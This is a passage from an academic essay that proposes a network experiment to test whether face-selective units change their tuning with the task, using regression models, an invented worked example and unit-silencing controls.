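Konkle and Alvarez provide the most direct evidence about category-selective units, because they followed face-tuned and scene-tuned units while changing only the goal. The units' response strength changed, and a change in gain is enough to explain this. Neither Ruthardt and colleagues nor Song and colleagues used a localizer to find face, body or scene units. The clearest tuning change, in Song and colleagues' relevance mark, occurred in a direction that was never selective for a category. Together, these results do not show that face units change what they prefer.

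The kinds of goals used also limit how well the experiments test the behavioural view, because most of the task signals name the thing to find, such as a Chihuahua, a fruit bowl or an eye. A network that strengthens its response to eyes after the prompt "eye" resembles a person searching a film for vehicles. It doesn't have to work out that eyes matter for judging whether someone wants to talk. Song and colleagues' spatial questions require a little more, since the model has to find an object that the question doesn't name and then strengthen its response to the properties it needs for the answer. An instruction to get past a dog would be much harder, because the model would have to work out that the dog's posture and the owner's grip on the leash matter.

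## How an experiment on a network could tell the views apart

To compare the three views directly, researchers would need to follow face-selective units in one network while varying both the images and the task. They could do this by combining two published proposals.

Ritchie and colleagues call for "task rich" designs, with many tasks as well as many images. In *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features*, Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2017) recommend images in which category and visual features vary independently, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

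### Finding units that the instruction can reach

The researchers could use one of Song and colleagues' vision-language models, put the instruction before the image, and record the units' activations at the image's positions in the language module. Models that require the image to come first would not work.

A localizer would then pick out the face-selective units, with a second set of photographs to confirm them. The network should receive no instruction during this step, because a social instruction would favour units that respond to faces mainly in social tasks, which would bias the later comparison.

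This step might fail. Topo-Omni's face units, for example, were in the vision encoder. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for other kinds of selectivity in the model's language module. Units that preferred sentences to lists of non-words had a d′ of 1.39, but units selective for thinking about other people's minds had a d′ of only 0.15. If a model had no reliable face units at its image positions, the researchers would need an encoder that accepts text, such as Ruthardt and colleagues'.

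### Crossing faces with signs of movement

Half of the test images show a face. Only some of the images in each half contain a sign of which way someone is about to turn. For example, a face might have its eyes turned to one side or hidden behind sunglasses, and a car seen from behind might have one indicator lit or both.

The network processes each image twice, once with a navigation instruction and once with a social one. The navigation instruction might be "You are about to walk past. Which side should you take?" and the social one "How friendly does whoever is here seem?" Neither mentions faces, eyes or lights, so the network has to infer which properties matter.

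For each unit, the researchers fit this model:

r = b0 + b1·category + b2·property + b3·task + b4·(category × task) + b5·(property × task) + error

Here r is the unit's response, measured relative to its response to a blank image. Category is 1 for a face and 0 for anything else, property is 1 if the image shows which way someone will turn and 0 if not, and task is 1 for navigation and 0 for the social task. The coefficients b1 and b2 are the effects, in the social task, of a face and of a cue to which way someone will turn. The coefficients b4 and b5 are how much those effects change in the navigation task, and b3 is how much the response to an image with neither a face nor a cue changes.

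Because each image appears under both instructions, the researchers can also subtract one response from the other:

navigation response − social response = b3 + b4·category + b5·property + error

Anything about an image that affects both responses equally cancels out. A network normally gives the same response to the same input, so the remaining error comes from differences between images. Adding new images would make the estimates more precise, but repeating the same ones would not.

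### What each view predicts

| | Category view | Behavioural view | Feature view |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | Positive, even when visual features are matched | Usually positive, because faces often matter | Near zero when features are matched |
| b2 | Near zero for non-faces | Zero or positive | Near zero when features are matched |
| b4 and b5 | Zero, or in proportion to b1 and b2 | b5 positive and out of proportion to b2 | Zero, or in proportion to b1 and b2 |

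The category and feature views make the same prediction about the task, so only b1 can separate them. Bracci and colleagues use the term "residual categorical effect" for an effect of category that remains after accounting for visual features. If a unit responds only to features that are common in faces, those features should explain its whole preference for faces, leaving no residual effect.

The prediction for b2 needs a further check, because Kanwisher expects a face region to encode how faces differ, which could include gaze. A unit that responds to gaze in faces but ignores indicators on cars would fit her view. The equation can't show this difference because it assumes that a sign of turning has the same effect on faces and non-faces. Researchers could test for it by adding a category × property term or fitting the two groups separately. *Neuronal tuning and population representations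 of shape and category in human visual cortex* (Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues, 2024) found such interactions between shape and category at many recording sites.

The behavioural prediction for b5 assumes that a unit follows whatever matters for the current task. But Ritchie and colleagues make their prediction about gaze and navigation for scene regions and link face regions to social life, so a face unit might never respond to a car's indicator. The researchers should therefore run the same analysis on scene units. A fairer test for face units would replace signs of turning with signs of friendliness, such as a smile or a dog's wagging tail, which should matter more in the social task.

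### A worked example with invented numbers

These invented means are for two units that a localizer would label as face detectors:

| Image | Unit A, social | Unit A, navigation | Unit B, social | Unit B, navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, eyes to one side | 7 | 10.5 | 7 | 9 |
| Face, sunglasses | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Car, one indicator lit | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Car, both indicators lit | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

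In the social task, the units respond identically. Each unit's response is 2 for a car with both indicators lit (b0). The response increases by 4 if the image shows a face (b1) and by 1 if the image shows which way someone will turn (b2).

In the navigation task, all of unit A's responses grow by half. Its b3 is 1, its b4 is 2 and its b5 is 0.5. Although b5 is positive, this is only a gain change. If a task multiplies every response by g, then

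b3/b0 = b4/b1 = b5/b2 = g − 1

and for unit A all three ratios are 0.5. Unit A therefore fits the category view, and it would also fit the feature view if b1 fell to zero with matched images.

Unit B changes its tuning. The effect of a face falls from 4 to 2, so b4 is −2. The effect of a sign of turning rises from 1 to 5, so b5 is 4. The ratios are 0, −0.5 and 4. Unit B now responds more to a car with one indicator lit (7) than to a face in sunglasses (4), which neither the category view nor the feature view predicts.

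With real data, the ratios would be unreliable whenever b1 or b2 was close to zero. It would be safer to compare two models, one in which the navigation responses are the social responses multiplied by a single constant, and one in which each coefficient can change separately. If the second model predicts responses to new images no better than the first, there is no good evidence of a tuning change.

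### Matching features, words and images

In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) show how to check whether category can be predicted from simple visual features. One of their image sets had 54 grey photographs, one for each combination of six categories, such as animals and tools, and nine shapes. They described the photographs with GIST, a summary of the coarse and fine edges in each part of an image, then trained a classifier on some shapes and tested it on others. The classifier identified the right category only 10% of the time, less than the 17% expected from guessing. The final layers of all four networks they tested still grouped the photographs partly by category.

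Their other set crossed two categories with two kinds of shape, but when people arranged the 32 images by shape and then by meaning, the two arrangements had a correlation of 0.48. The design had not fully separated the two properties in people's judgments. In the hypothetical experiment, volunteers should therefore rate how face-like each image looks and how clearly it shows a turn. The researchers could use these ratings in the equation instead of ones and zeros.

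Sunglasses also change what a face looks like. To avoid this, the researchers could paste the same sideways-looking face onto a person walking and a person sitting on a bench. They could also paste the same car, with one indicator lit, onto a road and onto a transporter. The face and the car would be identical in both versions, and only the surroundings would determine whether they showed where someone was about to go. But no design can match every feature. As Bracci and colleagues acknowledge, if the visual system builds categories out of features, removing all the features would remove the category too.

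Some units may respond to the words of the instruction. The researchers could identify these units by pairing each instruction with a plain grey image, then exclude any unit whose response differs between instructions. They should also use several wordings of each instruction and at least two tasks of each type. On the behavioural view, switching from judging friendliness to judging whether someone wants to talk should alter b5 less than switching to navigation does.

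Images irrelevant to both tasks, such as teapots, would help show whether an instruction raises every response. Song and colleagues ran a similar check with two overlapping shapes. Asking about the front shape strengthened the coding of its colour and form, while scores for colours and shapes missing from the picture barely changed.

The researchers must also measure the coefficients on images they did not use to choose the units. If they tested 1,000 face units at p < 0.05, about 50 would seem to change with the task by chance. Holding out a whole kind of image would be better still, for example by fitting the model on cars and testing it on cyclists with one arm stretched out. Bracci and colleagues describe a brain study that did this. It trained a decoder to distinguish bodies from clothing on one pair of matched shapes, such as hands and gloves, and tested it on another, such as torsos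 and shirts.

### Silencing the units under each task

A unit's response could change with the task even if the network did not use the change, so the researchers should also silence the face units at the image positions and measure the network's performance on each task. They could compare its friendliness judgements with people's ratings of the faces, and its choice of side with the correct answer for images that show a turn.

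If the units are used only for faces, silencing them should impair both judgements about faces but not the choice of side for cars and cyclists. If they represent the properties that matter for getting past someone, silencing them should also impair the choice of side for cars and cyclists. If they represent general features, performance should drop most for images rich in those features, regardless of what the images show.

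*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) shows that silencing also needs good controls. The study tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. One localizer selected units by comparing their responses to stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs, and the other compared responses to hard and easy sums. Silencing the top 1% of units did not reduce accuracy on the matching tasks significantly more than silencing random units or the least active ones. On one set of mathematics problems, silencing the least active units reduced accuracy the most. Silencing units chosen with the sums also reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs more than silencing units chosen with the belief stories.

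These localizers used text, and the one for beliefs had only ten stories of each kind, so a face localizer with hundreds of photographs may work better. But without the control units and the comparison across tasks, Jamaa and colleagues could have mistaken any drop in accuracy for evidence that the localizer had worked. The hypothetical experiment should likewise compare face units with scene units and with equally active random units.

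Another test would leave the units intact. *Using neural distance to predict reaction time for categorizing the animacy, shape* examines whether information in brain activity predicts how quickly people respond, which it might if the brain uses that information. With a network, researchers could test whether images that activate a unit more strongly also get more confident answers, and whether this happens in only one of the tasks.

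### Would an instruction count as a goal?

Ritchie and colleagues could dismiss a negative result on the grounds that the network had no goal, because they tie relevance to actions that an animal plans and carries out. A model asked which side to take only produces a few words, and a wrong answer won't make it collide with anyone.

But the same objection applies to much of the human evidence. A volunteer in a scanner doesn't have to walk past anyone either, yet Ritchie and colleagues recommend button-press tasks as the simplest way to make experiments task rich. If a button press can stand in for a goal, a written answer probably can too, at least partly. A network that controls a simulated body would be a better test. Its task signal could set the goal as either getting through a crowd or approaching someone in it, and training could penalise collisions and failed approaches.

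A positive result would show that a face-selective unit can change its tuning with the task, but not that the human FFA does. To test the FFA, researchers would have to scan volunteers as they view the same images under the same instructions, and record their eye movements.

### What a null result would mean

If b5 were zero, the cause might be the network's architecture. The network could leave the image positions unchanged and combine gaze with the instruction only when it generates its answer. To check, the researchers could ask it Song and colleagues' questions about coloured shapes and measure the same layers. If those questions changed the image positions but the navigation instruction did not change the face units' tuning, the null result would be much more informative.

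The network must also be able to do both tasks. If it can't predict which way a person will turn, there is no reason to expect its face units to respond to signs of turning. The task shouldn't be too easy either. If Poncet and colleagues are right about hard distinctions, slight shifts of gaze would be better than obvious ones.

### When the property depends on the category

Some properties can't be varied independently of category. Gaze requires eyes, so researchers can't compare faces with non-faces that have gaze. The hypothetical experiment avoids this by using a broader property that faces and cars can share, a sign of which way someone will turn. However, a network may have to recognise an indicator as part of a car before it can interpret the light. A network that takes video could help, because researchers could show it plain geometric shapes that seem to chase or avoid one another.

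A defender of categories could also describe unit B as a detector for "things about to turn". Bracci and colleagues count functional groups as categories, including things people handle in a certain way and things that pose a threat, so this reply isn't far-fetched. But the defender would still have to explain why the unit responds so much more to these things in one task than in the other, since a car with its indicator lit is about to turn whether or not anyone needs to get past it. If the defender narrowed the category to "things about to turn that matter for what I am doing now", the category itself would depend on the goal, and the two sides would disagree about little except the word "category".
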